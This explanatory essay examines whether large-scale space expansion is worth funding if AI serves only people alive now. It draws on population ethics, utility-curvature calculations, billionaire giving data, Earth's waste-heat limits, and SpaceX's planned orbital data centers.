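# Cosmic expansion when only living people's interests count

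## The case for settling space and whose interests it rests on

Space settlement means founding lasting societies away from Earth, on other bodies in the solar system or around other stars. Supporters' reasons for it include exploration, raw materials and insurance against a disaster on Earth. The best-known moral argument is that other stars could support vastly more people than Earth can, so fewer people get to live for every year those stars go unused. Nearly all of these people are unborn. Whether their interests count may soon matter in practice, because advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make large-scale expansion possible, and the AI systems that carry it out may serve only people who are alive now.

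### Astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) set out the argument in a short article in the journal *Utilitas*. Stars pour out energy whether or not anyone uses it, and astronomical waste is Bostrom's name for the value that goes missing in the meantime. To estimate it, Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, and put the number of its stars at 10¹³. A planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and drawing on the energy of one star, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, and Bostrom assumed that a computer simulating a brain and enough of its surroundings would produce experiences like ours. That gives

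10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ minds at any one time.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means the loss of about 10³⁸ potential lives. Bostrom rounds this to 10²⁹ lives per second, but a century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the figure is closer to 3 × 10²⁸.

Anyone who doubts that computers could have minds can use a second estimate, in which people stay biological. With 10¹⁰ people living around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom did not think this mattered much because even the smaller number is enormous. The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up across people, and that this value does not fade much merely because it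 comes later. One can accept these assumptions without being a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total well-being they produce.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly, because a civilization that destroys itself never settles anything. Existential risk is the risk of extinction, or of some disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. By Bostrom's estimate, reducing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a civilization has a probability *p* of surviving, and *T* years of starlight to use if it does, so that its expected value is proportional to *pT*. If a delay of *d* years adds 0.01 to *p*, the value becomes (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*). This equals the original value when *d* = 0.01*T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01), which is never less than 0.01*T*. Galaxies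 last for billions of years, and even if *T* is only one billion, the break-even delay is at least 10 million years.

A later estimate by a different method gives an even longer delay. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that the expansion of space carries about three galaxies out of our reach each year. That is one part in 5 billion of the total, so losing 1 percent would take 50 million years. Ord concludes that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion.

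### Whose value it is

Living people are a tiny share of the people counted in these estimates. Even on the biological estimate, a delay of less than a thousandth of a second forgoes more potential people than the eight billion now alive. Living people are also far outnumbered under much more modest assumptions. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, uses a figure from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that doesn't depend on reaching other stars. They assume a 1 percent chance that civilization lasts the billion years for which Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people in each century. That gives 10¹⁵ future people in expectation, or more than 100,000 for each person alive today. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether it is a loss when a happy person never comes into being. This is a question in population ethics, the part of moral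 philosophy that deals with choices about who and how many will exist.

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whether that well-being goes to people who already exist or to new people. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, express the value of a population as *N* × *Q*, the number of people times their average well-being. A population of 100 people at level 10 is then as good as one of 200 people at level 5, since both total 1,000 units. Settling the stars raises *N* beyond anything possible on Earth, which is why the total view strongly supports the astronomical waste argument. The main objection to the total view is that, by the same formula, any population of very happy people is worse than some larger population in which every life is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. Some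 defenders of the total view distrust our intuitions about such large numbers, and others accept the result, pointing out that every rival theory also has unwelcome results.

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and a person who never exists is not there to be worse off. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, distinguished two reasons for having a child. The first is that the child would be happy, and the second is that the child would make others happier. Only the second counts on a person-affecting view. Narveson later described the paper's main point as a commitment to making people happy but not to making happy people. Many find this intuitive when they think about ordinary decisions to have children. But the simplest version of the view implies that creating a population with mediocre lives is just as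 good as creating a different population with wonderful ones. Most people who hold such views also want to say that creating a miserable life is bad, though creating a happy one is not good. Chappell and colleagues find it hard to justify that asymmetry on principle, and they report that utilitarians have largely rejected person-affecting views.

Bostrom redid the calculation counting only people alive today, assuming at first that none of them will live long enough to use distant stars. Extinction would then take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years of life in total. Bostrom puts that in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes reducing the risk very important but no longer more important than everything else. Delaying settlement would do no harm, since no living person loses anything when a distant star burns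 unused. But Bostrom did not think the assumption was safe, and gave at least a 1 percent chance that some living people will survive to share in the settlement of space. He left open how much they would gain. If they would gain a lot, speed matters again, because anyone who dies before the technology arrives gets none of it. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to trade speed against safety, while someone who holds the total view should always choose safety.

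All of this depends on giving unborn people a weight of zero or almost zero. Gottlieb accepts that a strict person-affecting view "puts a dent" in the claim that the future has astronomical value, but holds that the claim probably survives a moderate one, on which new happy lives count for something. The arithmetic supports this. If 10¹⁵ people are to come and eight billion are alive now, the unborn together outweigh the living if each counts for more than about eight millionths of a living person. There is therefore little middle ground between a case for settling space that future people dominate and one that rests on the living alone.

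### AI that serves only the living

A principal is a person or body whose instructions or interests an AI system serves. A presentist principal set is a group of principals who are all alive now, served by AI that gives no independent weight to anyone who might exist later. A future grandchild can still count, but only through the wishes of living people, such as a grandparent.

Such an arrangement concerns whom the AI works for, and it can hold even if the person-affecting view is false. Some of the principals may believe the total view. The arrangement is also narrower than most person-affecting views. Bostrom's version also covers people who will come to exist, and many philosophers who see no value in creating happy lives would still work hard to prevent a future full of miserable ones. An AI with a presentist principal set would try to prevent that future only if living people stood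 to lose from it or cared about it.

There are several reasons to expect AI of this kind, though none is conclusive. Developers name existing parties as principals. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, lists itself, the businesses that build on its technology, and the end users. It also has Claude weigh helpfulness against other values, so people outside the list may count too. The usual method of alignment, the work of getting AI to act as people intend, is another reason. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) says much of the field treats human preferences as a target that a system infers from behavior or feedback, which only living people can provide. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) proposes that AI developers regularly elicit the preferences of affected populations, for instance by voting, and update their models to match. This would make the process more democratic, but people who do not exist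 yet still could not take part.

Political practice is weaker evidence. Voters and governments usually put little weight on people who might be conceived in future millennia, and they spend much more on the present population than on nuclear waste or the climate. But they do spend something on both, and rules for nuclear waste cover hundreds of years. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say most people care about the existence of future generations, but only to a limited extent. They argue that a democratic government would lose most citizens' support if it demanded extreme sacrifices from them for the sake of those generations. If AI is accountable to the same citizens, it will probably face the same limits.

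When only living people count, it matters what one counts as serving them. A person's interests are whatever makes that person's own life go better, such as health, safety, comfort, company and more years. Wider preferences cover everything else the person would choose or pay for, including the survival of humanity or a flourishing society that the person will never see. In an example from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), an old man might gain from the early arrival of very powerful AI and yet prefer to wait for his grandchild's sake. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Shulman and Thornley note that if well-being consists in getting what one wants, a thwarted moral commitment is itself a personal loss. The distinction is still useful because preferences about the far future change easily. In a survey they cite, 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction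 uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. *Constructive Alignment* adds the worry that people form their preferences partly through dealing with AI. An expansion justified by wider preferences may therefore rest on preferences that the AI helped to form.

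### The funding test and four distances

An expansion project receives funds only if its expected benefit to living people exceeds its cost to them. Each possible benefit counts in proportion to its probability, so a project that is unlikely to succeed can still be funded if its potential benefit is large enough.

Shulman and Thornley made this kind of calculation for measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters in the United States. They estimated that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assumed that they would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the measures are worth $646 billion if the benefits arrive only at the end of the decade and are discounted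 by 7 percent a year. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Other projects pass only if wider preferences count. Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization. Few living people would get a place in one, but if each American were willing to pay $5 a year for such goods on moral grounds, the government could justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on them. A colony around another star could well also pass only if wider preferences count, so there is reason to run the test twice, once on interests alone and once with wider preferences added.

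Much will depend on how far a project goes, and the main differences are between four ranges of distance. The nearest is the solar system, where sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach Earth and some four hours to reach Neptune. The second is the nearby stars, from Proxima Centauri, a little over four light-years away, to those perhaps a hundred light-years away. Even a radio message takes years or decades to reach them. The third is the rest of our galaxy, which is roughly 100,000 light-years across, and the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies it belongs to. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is a little more than 2 million light-years away, according to OpenStax's *The Universe on the Large Scale*. Gravity holds the Local Group together, so its galaxies (55 by Ord's count) will stay within reach of one another however much space expands.

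The fourth distance is the reachable universe, the region that a craft leaving today could ever reach given the accelerating expansion of space. Ord calls it the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light-years for anything moving at the speed of light, and proportionally less for slower craft. It contains about 20 billion galaxies. Everything beyond the Local Group is receding, and in about 150 billion years all of it will be permanently out of reach. Most of the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's sum are at this fourth distance, farther from any living person than Andromeda is.

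## How much living people would gain from more resources

How far an expansion is worth funding depends partly on how much living people would gain from extra energy and matter, which Bostrom thought was not obvious. Today, wealth adds little to people's lives once it has met their basic needs. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But a civilization able to settle a supercluster would probably also have new ways of turning resources into well-being. It could enlarge people's minds and give them more subjective time, which would exceed calendar time for a mind running on fast hardware. Bostrom saw no clear reason why further gains in mental capacity or subjective time should become much less valuable beyond some level. If they don't, even a small chance of living for billions of subjective years is worth an enormous amount to people alive today.

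The two sides differ over marginal utility, the benefit a person gets from one more unit of resources. It clearly falls for ordinary goods. A second car, for example, is worth less than the first. The important question for space settlement is how fast it falls.

### Four utility functions

A utility function gives a person's well-being at each level of consumption. In the simplest one relevant to the question, well-being rises with consumption up to a fixed threshold and then stops rising. Satiation is the point past which more resources add almost nothing to a person's well-being, and in this function it occurs abruptly at the threshold.

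Economists more often use a family of functions with constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here *c* is consumption, measured as a multiple of today's level, and γ (gamma) is the curvature parameter. Marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, is c^(−γ), so it falls by about γ percent when consumption rises by 1 percent. The parameter is also called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, because it determines how reluctant someone is to gamble a given fraction of their wealth.

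With γ = 2, doubling consumption cuts marginal utility to a quarter. Utility is then 1 − 1/*c*, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. For any γ above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1 ÷ (γ − 1). At γ = 1 the formula becomes the natural logarithm, ln *c*, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.69 units, and there is no ceiling. At γ = 0 utility is linear, so a person values twice the resources twice as much, at any scale.

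### An equal share of the Sun

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published estimate. It uses energy as a proxy for consumption and assumes that everyone alive gets an equal share. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Divided among 8.3 billion people, that is about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts each, or about 2,300 times what all of humanity uses now. Present use averages 2.4 kilowatts per person, so an equal share of the Sun's output would multiply each person's energy by 1.9 × 10¹³. With log utility, the gain is ln(1.9 × 10¹³), or about 31 units.

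A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars like the Sun multiplies the share by another 10¹¹ and adds ln(10¹¹), about 25 units. Four billion such galaxies, a fifth of the number that Ord puts in the reachable universe, add 22 more. Other values of γ give very different results:

| Curvature γ | Gain from today's level to a share of the Sun | Further gain from a galaxy | Further gain from four billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
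| 0 (linear) | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10³³ |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 31 | 25 | 22 |
| 2 | almost 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |

In every row, a 1 percent increase from today's level is worth about 0.01 units. With curvature 2, everything beyond the Sun adds almost nothing, and most of the Sun's energy isn't needed either. Increasing today's energy use a hundredfold brings 99 percent of the well-being that any amount could bring. A little over 1 percent of the sunlight that strikes Earth would supply that much energy.

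Log utility doesn't imply satiation, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. In the table, the galaxies are together worth 47 units, more than the Sun. Suppose someone who already has an equal share of the Sun can trade part of it for a 1 percent chance of an equal share of a galaxy. With log utility, that chance is worth more than a fifth of the Sun share. With curvature 2, it is still worth about 1 percent of the share, because the energy they give up, like the energy they might gain, is almost useless to someone so rich. When people are satiated, what they lose from expansion shrinks along with what they gain, and a slight improvement in health or safety would outweigh both.

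With log utility, the results hardly depend on the exact inputs. The Milky Way may have up to four times as many stars as the example assumes, but that would add only 1.4 units. Unequal shares would matter more. Someone who owned the whole Sun would be 23 units above a person with an equal share, and someone with a millionth of an equal share would be 14 units below. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation will probably keep increasing inequality, until the descendants of today's most patient AI investors control all the galaxies.

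Much of the evidence about which curvature is realistic comes from studies of income and well-being. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) cites several studies finding that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and one finding that rich countries are often past the point where using more resources adds much to well-being. Vallstrom infers that advanced civilizations may have no incentive to colonize entire galaxies, which would help explain why we see no sign of such civilizations. Vallstrom also expects old civilizations to be cooperative, and so to want a good reason before building anything with such a large impact.

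Log utility alone does not support Vallstrom's conclusion, since people who have it would still want galaxies if they had to give up little enough to get them. The incomes in such studies also differ by a factor of only perhaps a thousand, while going from today's energy use to a share of the Sun's output would be an increase by a factor of 19 trillion. The studies make curvature near 1 a sensible guess for the goods that people buy now, but they can't establish what people would do with goods that no one has invented.

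### Do selfish desires run out?

Many people who think about the long-term future expect that the living will soon have all they want for themselves and will use the rest of the universe according to their moral ideals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, sets out the reasoning. Most people have both self-interested and altruistic preferences. The self-interested ones usually weaken quickly as wealth grows, while the altruistic ones weaken slowly or not at all. A rich enough person with even a weak wish to do good will therefore spend almost everything on doing good.

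A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* gives the formula U = f(x) + y, where *x* is spending on oneself, *y* is altruistic spending, and *f* flattens out as *x* grows. For example, someone's utility might be ln *x* + *y* ÷ 10⁹, with both amounts in multiples of today's consumption. At today's standard of living, this person values an extra unit of their own consumption a billion times as much as an extra unit spent on the altruistic cause. Given an equal share of the Sun, they would keep a billion times today's average consumption and spend the other 99.995 percent of their share on the cause.

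Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a good argument that most resources will go to whichever preferences weaken most slowly as resources grow, but they reply that those preferences need not be altruistic. A self-interested preference can coherently be linear. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to their own image while knowing that the shrines benefit nobody. Some might care about positional goods, whose value depends on having more than other people, such as having more galactic-scale art installations than a rival.

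Any of these can replace the altruistic cause in the formula without changing the arithmetic. Someone whose desire for shrines was a billion times weaker than their desire for comfort would still devote 99.995 percent of a share of the Sun to shrines, and would go on using galaxies for them. Whether a person has even one desire that never flattens out therefore matters more than how steeply most of their desires do. This can also change a person's bargaining position. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who struck a deal today might get most of what they want from goods they tire of quickly. Once they were very rich, they would have only their linear desires left to bargain over, and those are much harder to satisfy.

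It is less clear that distant resources would benefit people by satisfying these desires. Years of bliss benefit the person who lives through them, but a shrine or a collected galaxy improves someone's experience only through the pleasure of owning it, and that pleasure probably does not double when the collection does. The shrine or galaxy counts as a full benefit only if well-being consists in getting what one wants. Positional goods can make each person eager to expand, but living people as a group gain nothing from them, since nobody's rank changes if everyone's holdings double. If AI serves living people jointly, the gains and losses in rank cancel out, and the resources spent competing for it are wasted.

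### What billionaires do with their money

If selfish desires saturated early, the very rich should already be giving away much of their wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill found little sign of this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5 percent. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth won't much increase the altruistic share of spending, especially once technology offers more ways to spend money on oneself.

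The $50 billion is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million in assets gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires gave the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group, they gave a little under $50 billion.

Tax records point to a higher figure, at least for Americans. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matches the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. From 2018 to 2020 the group's charitable contributions came to 0.6 percent of its wealth a year, about twice the rate that the worldwide estimate implies. If wealth returns 5 percent a year, that is 12 percent of the return. The paper calculates a similar share, 11 percent, of the group's economic income, which includes each owner's share of business profits even when the business does not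 pay them out. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts giving by the wealthy at a fairly steady 1 to 1.5 percent a year despite public campaigns to raise it. If that is a share of assets, it is 20 to 30 percent of the same assumed return.

Any such percentage depends on what counts as income. Balkir and colleagues put the top 400's total tax rate at 24 percent, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports estimates for the *Forbes* 400 from 38 to 73 percent, with charitable giving included at the high end. Even the highest of the giving figures leaves most of the income for other purposes.

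But most of that remainder does not go on luxuries. In another footnote, *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that charity may make up 20 to 50 percent of what billionaires spend, because they reinvest most of their income. If they give $50 billion, they spend $50 billion to $200 billion on themselves, or roughly 6 to 25 percent of the assumed $800 billion. This low consumption fits the view that people eventually have enough of the goods now on sale. Some owners reinvest to keep control of a company or to compete over the size of their fortunes. Others may plan to give later or to leave the money to their children.

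The billionaire figures are therefore mixed evidence about galaxies. They count against the prediction that rich people turn into philanthropists once their needs are met, but they also suggest that people can keep accumulating resources long after doing so has stopped improving their lives. An AI that followed such people's instructions would accumulate resources for them, while an AI that served only their interests would have much less reason to.

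### What one person could use

Trammell returns to satiation in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay on whether human work will keep its value. Trammell finds it hard to deny that the utility a person can get from any fixed set of conventional goods has an upper bound. Someone with warehouses full of fine cars, clothes and food, and robots that cook better than the best chefs, would rather have one concert ticket than double everything in the warehouses. But some people might be extremely far from having enough of three other goods: years of life, research into new products, and what Trammell calls "experience size", a modified brain's capacity for more well-being per unit of time.

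For someone who is perfectly patient, the value of extra years of life has no upper limit. But most people have some time preference: they care less about a benefit because it comes later. Trammell shows that if they discount at a rate ρ a year, *T* years at well-being *u* are worth *u*(1 − e^(−ρT)) ÷ ρ, which is always less than *u* ÷ ρ. At 1 percent a year, an endless life is worth the same to a person now as 100 undiscounted years, and the first century provides 63 percent of that value.

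#### Larger minds

Physics limits the size of a single mind, because its parts have to exchange signals and no signal travels faster than light. The estimates here are again original. Human perception works on a timescale of roughly a tenth of a second, and light covers 30,000 kilometers in that time. A mind that worked at this speed and used all its parts for each thought could be at most that wide, a little over twice the diameter of Earth. If it thought a million times faster, it could be only 30 meters wide. A signal would take about 17 minutes to cross a mind as wide as Earth's orbit, and 100,000 years to cross one as wide as the galaxy.

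Heat sets a second limit. All the energy a mind uses ends up as heat, which has to escape through its surface. A sphere 30,000 kilometers across, at room temperature, radiates about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ watts, or 28 equal shares of the Sun's output. If all 8.3 billion people had minds of the maximum size, they would need the output of 28 Suns. Sirius and Procyon, two bright stars less than 12 light-years away, together give off more than that. Hotter minds could use more power. Slower minds could too, because a mind that takes ten times as long over each thought can be ten times as wide, with a hundred times the surface. Minds as wide as Earth's orbit would take about 10,000 times as long as a human over each thought. Each could use about a third of the Sun's output, and 8.3 billion of them would need nearly 3 percent of a galaxy.

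Nobody knows whether well-being grows in proportion to a mind's size. Even if it does, the benefit may go to a different person from the one whose mind was enlarged. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the best experiences may be so alien that most people could not have them and remain themselves, much as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Someone offered a planet-sized mind might reasonably regard it as a successor and value its happiness about as much as other people's. The offer would be more attractive to someone with a more fluid notion of personal identity.

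#### More copies

Self-copies are digital duplicates of a living person, run because that person wants them. The copies don't have to exchange signals with one another to stay conscious, so the two limits on a single mind don't limit their number. Someone with a linear preference for copies, who values each additional copy as much as the last, could therefore use the resources of every star in reach.

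The difficulty is again who benefits. Once a copy starts to run, the original feels none of its experiences. People who think of the copies as literally themselves will see a thousand blissful copies as a thousand times the benefit. If they instead think of the copies as something like identical twins, they will see a thousand happy strangers who share their memories, and wanting copies will be closer to wanting descendants than to an interest of their own.

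#### New kinds of goods

Economic theory gives some support to the idea that new products keep marginal utility from falling. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, Trammell imagines a society whose only good is horses. Its economists would find that utility rises toward a ceiling as people acquire more horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone in that society could be with any number of horses, so new products must have raised the ceiling.

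Trammell's model has a range of *L* products, and a total consumption of *C* that people spread evenly across them. Utility within each product follows the curved function above, which gives

u = L × [(C ÷ L)^(1−γ) − 1] ÷ (1 − γ).

When γ is above 1, the ceiling is L ÷ (γ − 1), so doubling the range of products doubles the ceiling. Only products that people cannot easily replace with older ones count toward L. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not count, because two ordinary loaves would serve as well.

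The model could also explain why people avoid financial risk as if γ were high, yet save for a richer future as if it were low. In Trammell's model, people save partly because they expect better things to buy, and the interest rate is δ + γ(g_C − g_L), where δ is the rate of time preference and the two *g* terms are the growth rates of consumption and of the product range. If the interest rate is 4 percent, time preference is 1 percent, and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, an economist who ignored new products would calculate a γ of 1.5. If the product range grows by 1 percent a year, the true figure is 3. Trammell does not claim that this is the main explanation of the puzzle, and other models, in which people form expensive habits or try to keep up with their neighbors, also fit.

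Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) reprints the abstract of a later paper in which Trammell concludes that standard models overstate how far future growth will lead people to switch from consumption to other things. If so, living people may keep wanting resources for themselves for much longer than the early-satiation view predicts.

New products strengthen the case for distant resources only if their variety grows as fast as the supply of energy and matter. In the model, a galaxy is as useful per unit as the Sun only if it comes with 10¹¹ times as many kinds of goods. If a share of the Sun supported a million kinds, a share of the galaxy would have to support 10¹⁷, and someone who tried a new one every second would need three billion years to try them all. Better products also compete for people's limited time. Trammell makes a related point when discussing human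 performers, that people would pay to avoid most films, even ones they would mildly enjoy, because watching them uses up an evening.

Research might use far more resources than making the products it leads to. Trammell notes that research and development has risen from less than 1 percent of American output before 1950 to 3.5 percent today. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, it could be efficient to devote almost all resources to finding them. Living people could then benefit from very large amounts of computing without consuming much themselves, because one good design can serve everyone. Trammell expects research to keep raising the ceiling on utility for an extremely long time, but allows that utility might grow without limit yet more slowly than the logarithm of resources. In that case, a share of the galaxy would add fewer than the 25 units in the table.

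## Energy, industry and computing in the solar system

The research that Trammell describes could use enormous amounts of computing, and some investors are already paying to put computers in orbit. This is the kind of expansion that living people have the clearest reason to fund, because it could repay them within years, whether or not they care about future generations. A solar-powered satellite can start earning money soon after launch. Distance is hardly an obstacle, since a signal from 1,000 kilometers up reaches the ground in a few thousandths of a second, and one from the far side of Earth's orbit around the Sun takes only minutes.

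Investors will pay for industry in space only if it is cheaper than the same industry on Earth, or if Earth has no room for it. In the long run, heat is the main thing that could push industry off the planet.

### How much energy Earth can take

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The following estimate of how much heat Earth can take is original to this report. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so energy use can grow about sixtyfold before it equals 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight. At a steady 3 percent a year, this growth would take ln 60 ÷ 0.03, or about 136 years. In a fast expansion driven by AI, energy use could double every year, and the same growth would then take about six years.

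That much extra heat equals 2.4 watts per square meter of Earth's surface, about 60 percent of the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It would eventually warm the planet by a little under 2 degrees Celsius. One percent is not a threshold, but if growth continued exponentially, waste heat would match all the sunlight Earth absorbs in fewer than seven further doublings.

The limit is less strict for some energy sources than for others. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But panels that turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover nearly a fifth of the world's land to supply sixty times present use. People could also cancel some of the warming by reflecting sunlight away. Beaming power down from orbit would not help, since the energy still becomes heat wherever people use it. The work itself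 has to move off Earth, and computing is the easiest work to move because its product is information.

How much living people would lose by staying within the limit depends on the curvature of their utility. With curvature 2, they would have little reason to go beyond it. But with log utility, sixty times today's energy would add only about 4 units of utility, compared with 31 from an equal share of the Sun's energy.

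### Data centers in orbit

Investors are interested in orbit today because they are worried about electricity, not heat. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for the rocket company's stock offering, contains the commercial case. American electricity generation grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which SpaceX considers far too slow for AI. A solar array in space can collect more than five times as much energy per unit of area as one on the ground because it has constant sunlight and no atmosphere in the way. SpaceX wants to build data centers in orbit and send the results down through Starlink, its satellite internet network. The prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest date for the first satellites, though Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be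 Here Sooner*, reported in October that orbital computing might arrive by 2027.

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million of these satellites, and the FCC granted a license on November 25. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), a briefing named after the project, describes the license's terms as undemanding. SpaceX has to launch one satellite by November 2033, and it posted no bond. The FCC declined to carry out an environmental review and did not consider commercial viability. It accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometers, although SpaceX plans to put nearly all the satellites higher. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) adds that the license requires the full million by 2040.

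Each satellite would be 70 to 75 meters in size, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reports that on December 1 the chipmaker Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform it designed with SpaceX for these satellites.

#### Launch, cooling and cost

SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing power in orbit every year. It expects each metric ton of satellite to carry 100 kilowatts, so it would have to launch a million tons a year. By March 2026 it had launched about 7,400 tons in total. Its new rocket, Starship, is supposed to carry 100 tons at a time, so the goal would take 10,000 launches a year, or 5,000 if later versions carry twice as much. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. At 100 tons each, those launches would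 deliver 1.5 percent of the goal. Starship had reached orbit only twice when Canales wrote.

Cooling is also harder in a vacuum, where a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. By the standard formula for thermal radiation, a flat panel at 60 degrees Celsius radiates at most 1.4 kilowatts per square meter, counting both sides. A 100-megawatt data center would need at least 70,000 square meters of such panels, roughly the area of ten soccer fields.

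Cost estimates depend heavily on the price of launch. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates the cost of launching one GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, along with its share of the satellite. On SpaceX's present Falcon 9 rocket, the cost is about $74,000, more than the $30,000 to $40,000 price of an Nvidia H100 chip. At SpaceX's target price for Starship, it would be $1,600. Launch would then be a small expense, but the owner would still have to pay for radiators and solar arrays and write off chips that nobody can repair. In four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Canales concludes that Starmind may get as far as a pilot fleet. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the license, but the argument about launches rests mainly on SpaceX's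 own figures and on regulators' approvals.

SpaceX has warned investors that orbital data centers may never be commercially viable, as Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported in April. The warning is weak evidence against their viability, because American law requires companies to disclose risks, and disclosure helps protect them from lawsuits.

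The Next Web summarizes several other companies' plans. Starcloud, a startup, put an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025 and ran a language model on it the next month. By March 2026 it had raised $170 million and was planning a 200-kilowatt satellite for October. Google's Project Suncatcher aims to launch test satellites by early 2027, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has proposed a constellation of 51,600 satellites. There is very little computing in orbit so far, and the large figures are all plans.

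### What investors expect to get

The money comes from people who expect customers on Earth to pay them back soon. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing that answered the license's opponents, says the satellites are meant to meet the surging demand for AI computing. Inquisitr reports that the FCC also said the satellites would process data "to be used back here on Earth."

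According to the prospectus, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the use of about 325,000 GPUs in data centers on the ground, or about $3,800 per GPU per month. At that rate, rent from a GPU in orbit would cover its launch cost in 19 months on Falcon 9, or in less than two weeks at Starship's target price. These estimates exclude the cost of the chip, the satellite and operations. They also don't show that orbit is the better investment, because customers will pay no more for an answer computed in space. If orbit costs more, it makes sense only when enough capacity can't be built on Earth quickly enough. SpaceX's own record is evidence against such a shortage, since it brought the first parts of its two big ground data centers online in 122 and 91 days.

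SpaceX's spending fits this cautious reading. In the first quarter of 2026 it invested $7.7 billion in its AI business, more than three times as much as in rockets and Starlink together, and it describes that business as starting on Earth. But investors may still be putting a high price on the plans for orbit. There is a gap of more than $500 billion between one analyst's valuation of SpaceX and the price of its offering. SpaceWar attributes the gap to these plans, though hopes for Starlink or for AI on the ground could also explain part of it.

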